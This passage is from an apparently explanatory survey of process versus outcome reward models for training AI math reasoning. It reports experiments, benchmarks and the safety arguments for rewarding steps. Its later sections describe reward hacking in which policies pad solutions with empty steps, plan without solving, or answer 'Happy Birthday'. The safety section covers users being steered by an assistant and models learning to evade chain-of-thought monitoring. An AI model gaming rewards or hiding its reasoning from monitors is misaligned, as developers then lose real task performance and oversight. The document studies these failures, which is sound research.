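The team then tried the same reward models on recent exams, which had come out after they had compiled the training data. The tests were the American AP exams, which high-school students take for college credit, and the AMC mathematics competitions. For each question, the models chose among 100 solutions:

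| Exam | Questions | ORM | PRM | Majority voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 68.9% | 86.7% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 68.9% | 80.0% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 77.8% | 86.7% | 82.2% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 49.1% | 53.2% | 32.8% |
| All | 234 | 63.8% | 72.9% | 61.3% |

The PRM's lead over the ORM therefore didn't depend on having seen the test problems before, and it also held in two sciences. But the ORM did worse than majority voting on all three AP exams, so it was a weak baseline there. The PRM got ten more of the 150 questions on those exams right than majority voting did. Its gain over majority voting was much larger on the competition problems.

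### One judge for steps and whole solutions

The large models differed in too many ways to isolate why step labels helped. The PRM was trained on carefully chosen solutions and the ORM on random ones. The ORM had also learned to give high scores to right answers reached by wrong reasoning, because the answer check marks them as correct. Human labels were too expensive to collect in the numbers needed to separate these effects, so Lightman and colleagues used their large PRM in place of human labellers.

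They sampled between 1 and 200 solutions per problem from a much smaller model. Small reward models then learned from the same solutions with one of three kinds of label:

1. The large PRM labels each step up to the first one it considers incorrect.
2. The large PRM gives one verdict per solution, "correct" only if it accepts every step.
3. The answer check gives one verdict per solution.

The large PRM counted a step as incorrect if it gave the "negative" label a probability above 20 per cent. The team chose this threshold because the PRM was slightly too likely to rate steps as correct.

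The first two kinds differ only in how often feedback is given, because the same judge applies the same standard of soundness in both. The reward model trained on step labels did better at every dataset size when choosing among 500 solutions at test time. So a reward model benefits from labels that show where the first mistake is, not just that the solution contains one.

The second and third kinds both give one verdict per solution, but one comes from the large PRM, which assesses the reasoning, and the other from checking the final answer. The large PRM's verdicts worked noticeably better than answer checks. Lightman and colleagues attributed this to solutions that reach the right answer by wrong reasoning, which the large PRM can reject. This is the closest either team came to showing that judging soundness adds something to checking answers. It is fairly good evidence, because the test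 counted only final answers and so gave the large PRM's verdicts no built-in advantage.

The team considered the second kind of label the fairer outcome baseline because they thought right answers with wrong reasoning were a bigger problem in MATH than elsewhere, but they left readers free to disagree. Which baseline is relevant depends on the question. For a developer who has an answer key and wants to know how much step labels add to the answer check, it is the third kind.

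In these comparisons, though, the large PRM labelled the steps instead of the experts. It was trained on human labels, so its labels would reflect some of the human labellers' judgement, but it also applied one fixed rule to every solution, while people differ in how they label. The small models may have learned more easily from its labels than they would have from the labels of many different people, which would make the benefit of step labels look larger than it would be with human labellers.

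Lightman and colleagues used the same arrangement to test their method of choosing solutions, a form of active learning. A small reward model scored 1,000 solutions per problem. For each training set, 80 per cent of the solutions were the highest-scoring ones with wrong answers, and the rest were the highest-scoring ones that remained, whether right or wrong. From the slopes of the learning curves, the team estimated that labelling these solutions was 2.6 times as efficient as labelling random ones. The model trained on the largest set performed slightly below the trend, perhaps because taking 200 of the 1,000 solutions per problem left too little variety. Retraining the selecting model along the way made the process unstable and did not improve the results.

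If the estimate holds for human labellers, 10,000 well-chosen labels would be as useful as 26,000 random ones. The method requires an answer key to find the wrong answers, so part of the reduction in labels comes from outcome information.

### Why the two teams got different results

Lightman and colleagues attributed the disagreement to the amount of supervision. In their small-scale curves, a PRM trained on a few solutions does about as well as an ORM trained on many. The DeepMind team had few step labels and many answer checks, so it would find similar final-answer error rates for the two models. With more step labels, the PRM would have led to fewer errors than the ORM.

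With only 1,560 labelled solutions, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind started their PRM from the weights of their ORM, then trained it on the human labels at a twentieth of the ORM's learning rate. The ORM had already been trained on 96 solutions to each training problem, about 680,000 in all. The experiment therefore compared a large amount of outcome supervision with the same amount plus a small amount of training on human step labels. It shows that this extra training added little, but it doesn't show how a PRM trained on step labels alone would have done.

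Two other differences probably contributed. The DeepMind models chose among 96 solutions and the OpenAI models among up to 1,860, and the PRM's lead over the ORM grew with the number of solutions. MATH is also harder than GSM8K, so a failed attempt is less informative without knowing where the mistake is. But difficulty can't be the whole explanation, because the OpenAI team found that the PRM was also ahead on its easiest problems.

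### How outcomes shaped the step labels

Neither experiment shows what an expert can judge without knowing the correct final answer. Uesato and colleagues gave labellers a full reference solution. Lightman and colleagues withheld reference solutions to avoid biasing labellers towards one method, but gave them the final answer to help them resolve their own misunderstandings.

Knowing the answer makes step labelling much easier. If a labeller knows that the answer to the fraction problem is 14 and reaches x = 7 in attempt B without finding a mistake, they must have missed one and can go back to look for it. The same knowledge can mislead them in attempt C, because ending with x = 14 suggests that the steps are correct. Neither team measured how accurate its labellers would have been without knowing the answers.

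Both teams also used answer checks to choose which solutions people read, so as to find difficult cases. The OpenAI dataset contains six solutions with wrong answers for every one with a right answer. This was a sensible use of expensive labour, but it meant that labellers mostly located mistakes in solutions that had already failed the answer check, and less often judged whether a right answer rested on good reasoning.

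A cleaner experiment would give labellers randomly chosen solutions and hide the answers from them. It would train one reward model only on their labels and another only on answer checks of the same solutions, then use each to train a policy. Because the OpenAI team tested its reward models only by using them to select solutions, we can't tell from its results whether a policy trained with the PRM would have reasoned better or learned to exploit the PRM's mistakes.

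### The safety argument

Both teams also had safety reasons for preferring process rewards. One is that if people approve each step, training favours steps they understand, while outcome rewards favour any method that works, however obscure. Uesato and colleagues acknowledged that rating steps can be harder than measuring outcomes. A program can improve a computer chip's layout by measuring its power consumption and area, but rating each design decision takes detailed expert knowledge. They also noted that a model's written steps may not represent its internal reasoning.

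Their second argument concerns tampering, which means interfering with the source of the reward. Suppose an assistant is rewarded for its users' total satisfaction over several months. It could raise that total by steering users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If users instead rate each action when the assistant takes it, an action may still change what they want later, but that change can't affect the rating the action has already received. Training therefore gives the assistant no incentive to cause the change. Developers could instead penalise tampering, but only when they can detect it.

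The argument requires ratings that don't depend on later results. Uesato and colleagues pointed out that people may rate steps by how those steps turned out, which would still make the feedback outcome-based. This matters little when the result is an entry in an answer key, because the model can't change it. It would matter if experts rated the steps of a project after seeing results that the model could influence.

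Lightman and colleagues also argued that competition discourages developers from adopting safer methods when those methods reduce performance, a drawback known as an alignment tax. Their PRM picked more right answers than their ORM, so they described the tax as negative, at least in mathematics. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), which announced the work, went further and claimed that the method directly trains a model to produce reasoning that people endorse. But in the experiments, only the reward models learned from the step labels. A forum post with the same title similarly objected that the experiments measured capability and that the link to safety rested on analogy.

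The main reply to the safety argument is that rewarding visible reasoning can teach a model to write reasoning that merely looks good. OpenAI's stated practice has since moved away from such rewards. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out early guidelines for reinforcement learning. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*, one guideline is to hide a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer, from automated graders so that models don't learn to evade monitoring of that reasoning. However, Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* recounts that graders did see the chain of thought in some of the training of recent OpenAI models.

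A PRM that scores the chain of thought during training is an automated grader, so the guideline would rule it out. Graders could still check the steps of a proof or derivation that the model submits as its answer.

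## Where step labels come from and how accurate they are

Step labels can come from people, rollouts, or a language model that judges each step. People supplied the labels in the DeepMind and OpenAI experiments. The other two sources need no annotators, so developers can produce far more labels. But rollouts measure whether a step leads to success, while people and judging models can assess whether the step itself is sound.

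### How rollouts label a step

To label a step, a program gives a language model (the completer) the problem and the solution through that step. The completer writes eight endings, and the program checks their answers against the answer key. The *soft label* is the share of the eight answers that are right. The *hard label* is "correct" if at least one is right and "incorrect" otherwise.

Here are some made-up results for step 2 of the fraction problem:

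| Step 2 | Sound? | Completer | Right answers out of 8 | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5x = 6x − 14 | yes | strong | 8 | 1 | correct |
| 5x = 6x − 7 | no | strong | 3 | 0.375 | correct |
| 5x = 6x − 14 | yes | weak | 0 | 0 | incorrect |
| 5x = 6x − 7 | no | weak | 0 | 0 | incorrect |

The strong completer sometimes repairs the false line, so that line gets a hard label of "correct". The weak completer fails even from the sound line, so that line is labeled "incorrect". Both labels accurately estimate what the completer can do from that point, but they are wrong about whether the step is correct.

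In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) used this method to label about 440,000 solutions to GSM8K and MATH problems. To check the method, they labelled 160 GSM8K steps by hand. Hard labels from a 70-billion-parameter completer with four continuations matched the hand labels 86 per cent of the time, with a margin of error of about five points. The training labels came from a 7-billion-parameter completer with eight continuations, so they may have been less accurate.

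Hard labels became less accurate with more than four continuations. Suppose the completer reaches the right answer from a false step one time in ten. The step is labelled "correct" if any continuation succeeds, which happens 34 per cent of the time with four continuations and 57 per cent with eight. More continuations do help with sound steps on hard problems. If the completer succeeds from such a step one time in five, every continuation fails 41 per cent of the time with four and 17 per cent with eight. GSM8K is easy enough that the extra errors on false steps probably outweigh this benefit.

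Labels were also much worse when the completer had not trained on the questions it was labelling. This is a problem for difficult new questions, where step labels should in theory be most useful.

Math-Shepherd's PRM still chose answers well. Choosing among 256 solutions per problem from a 67-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, it solved 47.0 per cent of the 500 MATH test problems, compared with 45.3 per cent for the ORM and 45.4 per cent for majority voting. The PRM and the ORM learned from the same solutions and both got their labels from answer checks, so they differed almost only in how often they got feedback. However, the PRM's labels took many more answer checks, because every step needed eight.

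### Making rollout labels cheaper

Labelling all 16 steps of a solution with eight continuations each takes 128 continuations. In *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024) reduced this number with OmegaPRM, which uses binary search to find the first error. The program starts with a solution that has a wrong answer and runs continuations from its midpoint. If any continuation reaches the correct answer, the program searches the second half for the error; otherwise, it searches the first half. It then repeats the process on that half. Finding the first error among 16 steps takes four rounds, or 32 continuations at eight per round.

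The search assumes that the rollout labels are right. If a continuation from a midpoint after the error happens to succeed, the program moves to the later half and never finds the error.

OmegaPRM also stores the continuations in a tree and searches them for further errors. It prioritizes continuations that reach a wrong answer from a point where the completer usually succeeds, since these contain avoidable mistakes. Luo and colleagues collected over 1.5 million labels this way. With the resulting PRM and weighted voting, Gemini Pro solved 69.4 per cent of the 500 MATH problems, up from 51 per cent. Some of that gain comes from voting, so it doesn't measure label accuracy. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) starts the search at a point that depends on the problem's difficulty, which shortens the search from three rounds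 to two in the paper's example.

Developers can also skip the rollouts and train a value model on the outcomes of finished solutions, which takes only one answer check per solution. *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning* (2023) explored using outcome labels alone to guide planning. Like rollouts, a value model trained this way estimates the chance that a partial solution will end in the right answer, not whether its steps are sound.

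### A test of finding the first error

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lets researchers compare these sources by scoring judgements of steps instead of final answers. It contains 3,400 solutions by twelve open models to problems from GSM8K, MATH and two olympiad-level sets, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. The model being tested has to identify the first wrong step or conclude that there is none. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on faulty solutions and its accuracy on sound ones, so a model that accepts every solution scores zero.

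The annotators had doctoral-level expertise in mathematics, but they hesitated when unsure how to solve a problem, so Zheng and colleagues gave them reference solutions. Three annotators labelled each solution. If they disagreed, a fourth and, if needed, a fifth labelled it too, until three agreed. The team discarded about 30 per cent of the solutions, nearly all because no three of the five annotators agreed.

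| Problems | Trace error | First three agreed, faulty solutions | First three agreed, sound solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 3.5% | 66.7% | 95.9% |
| MATH | 18.8% | 59.4% | 91.9% |
| OlympiadBench | 32.2% | 52.8% | 85.0% |
| Omni-MATH | 51.8% | 47.8% | 80.1% |

The agreement figures cover only the solutions that the team kept, so agreement on all solutions was lower. The trace error rates describe open models from 2024 or earlier, and newer models may do better. About half of these models' right answers to Omni-MATH problems came from solutions with at least one wrong step, and checking only the final answer would have rewarded all of them.

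### Three sources compared

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) at Alibaba's Qwen team compared the three sources of step labels in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter model separately on four sets of labels: two from rollouts, one from a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model that judged each step, and one from PRM800K's human labellers. They tested each resulting PRM on ProcessBench and also had it choose among eight solutions to each problem from seven mathematics and science tests.

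| Source of labels | Training samples | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench F1 | F1 on GSM8K | F1 on Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts (Math-Shepherd) | 440,000 | 64.3% | 28.9 | 62.5 | 7.7 |
| Rollouts (Qwen) | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 | 74.0 | 19.8 |
| Judging model | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 | 60.9 | 36.1 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 | 68.2 | 44.3 |

Human labels gave the best ProcessBench score with the fewest samples, including on olympiad problems, although PRM800K covers only MATH. But only the Qwen rollouts and the judging model labelled the same solutions. PRM800K contains different solutions, generated by models based on GPT-4, and OpenAI's team deliberately picked convincing wrong ones. That choice may explain some of the human labels' ten-point lead over the judging model. The Qwen team could have separated the effect of the labels from the effect of the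 solutions by having its judging model relabel the PRM800K solutions.

In the cleaner comparison, the PRM trained on the judging model's labels scored 6.4 points higher overall than the one trained on Qwen's rollouts, though the rollout-trained PRM did better on GSM8K. On Omni-MATH, the rollout-trained PRM accepted 54 per cent of the sound solutions, while the other accepted 95 per cent. We would expect this gap if the models completing the rollouts often failed on hard problems even after sound steps, so that the PRM learned to reject those steps.

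Zhang and colleagues then kept only the solutions for which rollouts and the judging model agreed on where the first error was, about 40 per cent of the 860,000. A PRM trained on these did much better on ProcessBench than one trained on all the rollout labels, and about as well as one trained on all the judging model's labels. Filtering therefore reduced the amount of training data, but every solution still needed labels from both sources first.

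The team's released PRMs use this filter. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 73.5 on ProcessBench and the 72-billion-parameter version scored 78.3. The judging model had helped label their training data but was worse at finding errors, scoring only 61.2 even with a majority vote over eight attempts.

Hard and soft labels performed about the same before filtering, but hard labels did much better after it. The most lenient threshold for hard labels worked best, counting a step as correct if at least one of eight completions succeeded. Stricter thresholds lowered the scores, probably because they mislabel sound steps on problems that the completer usually gets wrong.

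### Why best-of-N scores misled developers

Best-of-N selection ranked the sources differently. Qwen's rollout labels gave the highest selection accuracy in the table, and human labels did worse than the judging model's labels. All four PRMs did worse than majority voting, which scored 66.2 per cent. A developer who relied on this test would have chosen rollouts and might have concluded that human labels added nothing.

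The test counts only final answers. If only one of eight solutions has the right answer but reaches it through a wrong step, a PRM that detects the mistake and rejects the solution loses the point, while one that misses the mistake gets it. ProcessBench includes 259 Omni-MATH solutions with right answers and wrong steps. The PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's labels found the first error in 1.2 per cent of them, the PRM trained on PRM800K in 28.2 per cent, and Qwen's released 7-billion-parameter PRM in 56.0 per cent.

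Some PRMs had become close to ORMs in practice. A solution's lowest step score largely decides its ranking, whether developers multiply the scores or take the minimum. Zhang and colleagues found that four public PRMs gave their lowest score to the last step, which usually contains the answer, in more than 40 per cent of solutions. Best-of-N results also reveal little about how well a model checks steps. Qwen's own 72-billion-parameter ORM got 68.9 per cent in best-of-8 selection, almost the same as the 69.3 per cent of the PRM of equal size, but it scored 38.9 on ProcessBench against the PRM's 78.3.

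Multiplying step scores also makes little sense for a PRM trained on rollouts. If the PRM estimates the chance of a right answer as 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9 after each of three steps, the best estimate for the whole solution is 0.9, not the product, 0.225. Using the last score improved selection with several such PRMs, though it also turns them into outcome models.

### Asking a general model about each step

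Better judging models than the one in the Qwen comparison were already available at the time. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model from 2024, scored 87.9 on ProcessBench without any training on step labels, while the best public PRM at the time scored 42.1. A reasoning model can work through each step before giving a verdict, whereas these PRMs give a score immediately. The ranking of people above judging models may therefore not hold for stronger judges.

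Results from 2026 still favour good step labels over improvised ones. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reports a 9.2 per cent improvement on ProcessBench over a supervised PRM trained under the same conditions, but Qwen's PRM had the best overall score. A PRM trained on pseudo-labels, which are a program's guesses at the real labels, did very badly. The paper concludes that process annotations remain particularly important for finding errors. Qwen's labels came from rollouts and a judging model, so this isn't evidence for human annotation. *ScalePRM* (2025) and *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) describe attempts to train PRMs without answer keys or annotators.

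*Decision Models Are General-Purpose Process Reward Models* (Fan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) introduces DM-PRM, a method that scores steps without training a reward model. It uses a commercial "decision model", which answers yes/no questions with probabilities, to estimate the probability that each step made progress towards completing the task. DM-PRM then subtracts the average probability for steps in the same group of attempts, divides by the standard deviation of those probabilities or 0.1, whichever is larger, and adds a multiple of the result to the usual advantage.

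Fan and colleagues tested DM-PRM on text-based household tasks and a simulated shop, not on mathematics. It raised the success rate of a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO from 66 to 90 per cent on household tasks in familiar rooms, from 64 to 93 per cent in new rooms, and from 59 to 72 per cent in the shop. The decision model could still distinguish useful steps from useless ones when all eight attempts at a task failed, as they often did early in training.

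Rewarding individual steps also caused two problems. When a fixed rule replaced the decision model and rewarded any valid, non-repeated action that had an effect, the policy learned to keep looking around and performed worse than with GRPO alone. In the shop, untrained agents usually buy the wrong product, so the decision model gave purchases low scores and searches high ones. In a pilot run, the number of purchases in 128 attempts fell from 39 to 23 within three rounds of training. Fan and colleagues fixed this by comparing each action only with others of the same type.

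DM-PRM doesn't show that a general model can replace an expert's judgement of soundness, because the question given to its decision model is about progress, and the program also gives the model the attempt's outcome. The scores didn't simply copy that outcome. On household tasks, the kind of action explained 39 per cent of their variation and the outcome only 7 per cent. But some expert knowledge went into the questions instead of into labels. The question for household tasks spells out which moves count as useful, and the researchers chose the wording of the shop question by testing it on scripted attempts with known good and bad steps.

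On samples from ProcessBench and three similar tests, judging 1,000 solutions cost $0.06 to $0.73 with the decision model and $10.70 to $27.20 with Claude Sonnet 5. Fan and colleagues compared only cost and speed on these tests, so the decision model's accuracy at finding mathematical errors is unknown.

### What human labels still add

The case for buying human labels to train a mathematics PRM is now fairly weak. Qwen's released 7-billion-parameter PRM, trained without human step labels, scored 17 points higher on ProcessBench than the same base model trained on PRM800K's human labels. More human labels might close that gap, but they would be expensive.

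Human labels are harder to replace in tests than in training. Without the annotators behind ProcessBench, the Qwen team would have had only best-of-N scores, which were misleading. Other tests of step checking use people too. For PRMBench, a language model inserted errors into solutions and people verified the resulting labels, according to the survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025). The survey also lists MR-Ben, which extends error-finding to physics, chemistry, medicine, biology and code.

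By a rough estimate from ProcessBench's published agreement rates, each usable label took between five and six readings by doctoral-level mathematicians, even though the annotators had reference solutions and only had to find the first error. The 3,400 solutions that the team kept took about 11,900 readings, and the discarded ones add about 7,300 if each took five.

This still left the most contentious solutions without labels. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that discarding these solutions may have removed some particularly difficult problems, and that some of the remaining labels may be wrong. ProcessBench scores therefore measure agreement with experts only on solutions where the experts agreed with one another.

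## Step rewards against outcome rewards in reinforcement learning

A PRM that picks good solutions can still damage a policy trained on its scores. Several teams found this when they moved PRMs from selection to reinforcement learning, and DeepSeek, the Chinese company behind GRPO, gave it as a reason for training its reasoning model R1 on answer checks. The main causes are the rule that turns step scores into a reward and the PRM's own errors.

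### From selection to training

In best-of-N selection, the errors of a process reward model (PRM) matter only if one of the sampled solutions contains something the PRM overrates. Reinforcement learning trains the policy on the PRM's scores, so each overrated solution makes the policy more likely to write similar ones.

Suppose one solution in 10,000 contains a useless pattern that raises the PRM's score by 1. A sample of eight solutions has a 0.08 per cent chance of including the pattern. If a developer instead trains the policy on the same score, with a KL penalty of β = 0.1, the formula behind PRL implies that the best policy for that objective multiplies the pattern's odds by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. The pattern then appears in 69 per cent of solutions. A real run may stop before it gets that far, but every update pushes the policy in that direction.

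Reinforcement learning also exposes the PRM to text unlike its training data, which consist of serious attempts at problems. The policy can drift towards text that no one would have thought to label.

### Why summed scores reward padding

When an algorithm adds up step scores, as the step version of GRPO does, useless lines can raise the total. In the made-up scores below for the fraction problem, the padded versions begin with ten true but useless lines, such as restatements of the question, which score 0.97 each.

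| Solution | Step scores | Sum | Sum, plus 5 for a right answer | Worst step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, right | 0.99, 0.95, 0.98, 0.98 | 3.90 | 8.90 | 0.95 |
| A, padded | ten at 0.97, then as above | 13.60 | 18.60 | 0.95 |
| B, wrong | 0.99, 0.05, 0.10, 0.10 | 1.24 | 1.24 | 0.05 |
| B, padded | ten at 0.97, then as above | 10.94 | 10.94 | 0.05 |
| First line of A, then nothing | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

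A wrong solution padded with good lines can score higher than a correct solution without padding, even when a correct answer earns a bonus of 5. Scoring each solution by its worst step removes the benefit of padding, because adding ten good lines can't raise the lowest step score.

But worst-step scoring favors short solutions, because each further step is another chance of a low score. In the last column, the solution that stops after one line scores highest. Adding the answer bonus to the worst-step score fixes this, since A then gets 5.95 and the single line still gets 0.99.

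### Step scores from rollouts

In an early comparison, *DeepSeekMath* trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model with the step-reward and outcome-reward versions of GRPO, and the step version did better on GSM8K and MATH. The step labels came from rollouts, following Math-Shepherd, rather than from people. The outcome version also used a learned reward model, which scored each finished solution. The experiment therefore compares frequent with infrequent scoring by learned models, and provides little evidence about how a PRM compares with a plain answer check.

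The team expected an old reward model to become less reliable as the policy changed. In a separate experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model, they retrained the reward model on the policy's new solutions, mixed with 10 per cent older data. The policy improved over two rounds, mostly in the first.

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, did include a plain answer check. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model with PPO, which is older than GRPO and uses a critic. Every run gave 5 points for a right answer, and some runs added a reward model's scores, worth up to 1 point each. The step labels again came from rollouts, not people. They were hard labels based on eight continuations by a 7-billion-parameter model.

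| Reward | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 24.9% |
| Answer check | 30.6% |
| Answer check and ORM | 30.6% |
| Answer check and PRM, scores summed | 11.2% after one pass through the data |
| Answer check and PRM, scores normalised | 29.7% after two passes, 12.4% after five |
| Answer check and PRM, clipped | 30.3% |
| Answer check and PRM, differences | 30.7% |
| Answer check and PRM, clipped differences | 31.4% |

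When the reward was the sum of the PRM's step scores, accuracy fell to less than half its starting value after one pass through the data. The policy had learned to pad its solutions with empty steps. To find the tenth term of a sequence, it wrote lines such as "Understand pattern" and "Establish formula" without doing either, and the PRM scored them at 0.98 and 0.96. This solution earned 146 points in total, so it must have had well over a hundred steps. As training went on, some steps shrank to a single word or an emoji.

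The outcome reward model (ORM) made no difference. Gao and colleagues suggested that it was redundant because the exact answer check was already available. Uesato and colleagues had found that an ORM helped, but they used it to pick the best of 96 solutions for the model to imitate, not as an extra reward.

Two common remedies for length, dividing by the number of steps and charging a fixed penalty per step, could still leave padded solutions ahead of the originals. Gao and colleagues proposed two others:

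- **Clipping** subtracts a threshold η from each score and sets anything above zero to zero, so a step earns min(r − η, 0). With η = 0.9, every line of A earns 0 and so does all the padding, while the mistakes in B cost 2.45 points. A policy can then only gain by avoiding low-scoring steps.
- **Differences** pay each step its own score minus the next step's. The second-to-last step keeps its full score, and the last step gets only the answer reward. For A, the four step rewards are 0.04, −0.03, 0.98 and 0, which add up to 0.99, the score of the first step. With padding they add up to 0.97.

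The differences cancel much like the potential-based rewards of Ng and colleagues, but lack the same guarantee. From any step except the last, the rewards add up to that step's score plus the answer reward. A policy can therefore still gain a little by choosing steps that the PRM scores highly over steps that lead to the answer. But this gain can't grow with length, which was enough to stop the collapse.

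Clipped differences improved only slightly on the answer check alone. Across six models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, they raised MATH accuracy by an average of 0.4 points when the models always chose the most probable token. When the models sampled tokens, all six improved, by an average of 1.2 points.

### Worst-step scoring with a PRM trained on human labels

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, trained their process reward model (PRM) on PRM800K, whose step labels came from people. When the PRM chose among 1,024 solutions per problem from another model, it picked a correct one for 62.6 per cent of MATH problems, compared with 57.4 per cent for majority voting. It scored 57.5 on ProcessBench, well below Qwen's released PRM of the same size.

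When they used this PRM's summed scores as the reward, training collapsed at step 25, even in a run that also included answer checks. (Each training step is one update of the policy, after 512 solutions.) By step 80, the policy's average score on five mathematics tests had fallen from 39.5 before training to about 30. The PRM gave higher scores to lines that planned a solution than to lines that carried it out, because the latter often contained mistakes. Summing the scores widened this gap, and the policy learned to plan without solving the problems.

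In Cheng and colleagues' alternative, every step up to and including the worst one gets the worst step's score, and later steps get nothing. They reasoned that the earlier steps led the policy to its worst step, while the later ones can't change the minimum. In practice they used a smooth version, which replaces each score rᵢ with

rᵢ* = rᵢ × e^(−rᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(−rⱼ/T)

and then sums as usual. The fraction gives low scores most of the weight, and a smaller T makes this more extreme. At T = 0.1, the value they used in training, the false line in B gets 45 per cent of the weight and the sound first line almost none. The sum for B is 0.08, close to its worst score of 0.05.

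They trained three Qwen models on about 8,000 MATH problems. These are the average scores on the five tests:

| Reward | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 38.6 | 39.5 | 33.5 |
| Answer check | 43.8 | 48.3 | 40.6 |
| PRM, worst step | 45.6 | 48.3 | 40.3 |
| PRM, worst step, and some answer checks | 47.6 | 53.3 | 43.3 |

Cheng and colleagues report an average score of 49.3 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained with the PRM alone, but the five scores they list average 48.3, the same as with the answer check. So a PRM built on human labels roughly matched answer checks without using any answers for the training problems. On MATH, runs with a PRM reached the same accuracy in about 30 per cent as many training steps, although each training step takes longer because of the PRM scoring.

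These scores come from the best saved version of each policy, so they don't show what happened later in training. With the PRM alone, rewards kept rising after step 270 while the share of right answers fell sharply. The policy had started to answer problems with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. Cheng and colleagues saw this in every run that used only the PRM. The last row of the padding table shows the same weakness. The PRM scores each step from the text so far, so its score for a harmless opening doesn't depend on whether a solution follows.

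Answer checks on a tenth of the problems, about 800, prevented it. They may also have raised the scores (bottom row of the table), but the five-point gain on Qwen2.5-Math-7B comes almost entirely from nine more correct answers on a 40-question test. On the other four tests, the combined reward averaged about 46 and each reward alone about 45. The gains for the other two models were smaller but less dependent on a single test.

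Training with the combination still collapsed, at step 365, when the team doubled the weight of the PRM scores. Four steps earlier, some long and highly repetitive responses had begun to pass the answer check, and the policy quickly learned to repeat itself. The PRM did not prevent this because its training data contained no such repetition.

### Step rewards without a learned model

Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, avoided PRM errors by using a program to compute the process reward. They trained a very small model (0.5 billion parameters) on GSM8K with GRPO. The program compared the calculations in each of the model's steps with those in GSM8K's human-written solution, so people did not have to rate the model's steps. The process reward was the share of steps that matched, with a penalty for solutions more than 1.5 times as long as the human one.

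| Reward | Right answers, 1,319 problems | Valid reasoning, 45 problems |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 33.1% | 56% |
| Outcome only | 53.8% | 40% |
| 10% process, 90% outcome | 49.3% | not reported |
| 50% process, 50% outcome | 57.4% | not reported |
| 90% process, 10% outcome | 61.1% | 60% |
| Process only | 63.7% | 22% |

Training with the process reward gave accuracy about ten points higher than training with the outcome reward. A small model fails often, and partial credit lets GRPO learn from groups in which every answer is wrong. But the last calculation in a GSM8K solution usually produces the answer, so this process reward includes much of the outcome reward. It also favours one route to the answer, so a sound solution with different intermediate results would score badly.

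However, the reasoning was worse after process-only training. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that served as the judge, found valid reasoning in only 10 of 45 solutions, compared with 18 after outcome-only training. The process-only solutions also differed more in length from the human ones, by an average of 6.5 steps compared with 3.6 for the outcome-only solutions. The paper's results table supports these figures, although its abstract states the opposite on both points. Rewarding the model for matching individual calculations evidently did not teach it to connect them into an argument.

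Each result comes from a single training run, so another run might change the order of some rows. The low score for the mixture with 10 per cent process reward, which did worse than no process reward, could easily be due to chance. The 45 solutions are too few for a precise estimate, and no one checked GPT-4o's verdicts against human ones.

### DeepSeek's reasons for dropping PRMs

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports what a developer decided and why, without a controlled comparison. It says that DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the precursor of R1, using only programmed checks of whether the answer was right or the code passed its tests, and whether the response had the required format. The model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. This shows that a model can learn to reason well without step ratings, but not that step ratings would have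 made it worse.

DeepSeek avoided both outcome reward models and process reward models (PRMs) for reasoning tasks because it had seen policies exploit them in large-scale training, and because retraining them takes a lot of computing power and complicates the process. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs how several research projects developed, lists two further reasons from DeepSeek's account of trying PRMs early in the project. Steps in general reasoning are hard to define, and the correctness of an intermediate step is hard to judge.

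The scale of training makes the concern about exploitation plausible. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps with 512 solutions per step. Cheng and colleagues used the same number of solutions per step, and their best PRM-only method broke down at step 270. A more accurate PRM might last longer, but it would have to last nearly forty times as long to complete a run the length of R1-Zero's.

DeepSeek had similar trouble with reward models that score whole responses, so the problem isn't specific to scoring steps. For general requests, where no program can check the answer, it trained R1 with a reward model that predicts which response is more helpful. It used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 training steps, because longer use could lead to reward hacking. DeepSeek also rewarded the reasoning itself for the share of words in the target language, which a program calculated,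 to stop R1 from mixing languages. This made the reasoning more readable but slightly reduced performance.

According to Cheng and colleagues, Kimi k1.5, an early 2025 reasoning model from another developer, also did well with outcome rewards for verifiable answers.

### Expert ratings and learned imitations of them

No expert rated the policy's outputs during training in any of the controlled experiments. Only Cheng and colleagues used human step labels, and in their experiment a PRM trained on those labels scored the policy's text, which the labellers had never seen.

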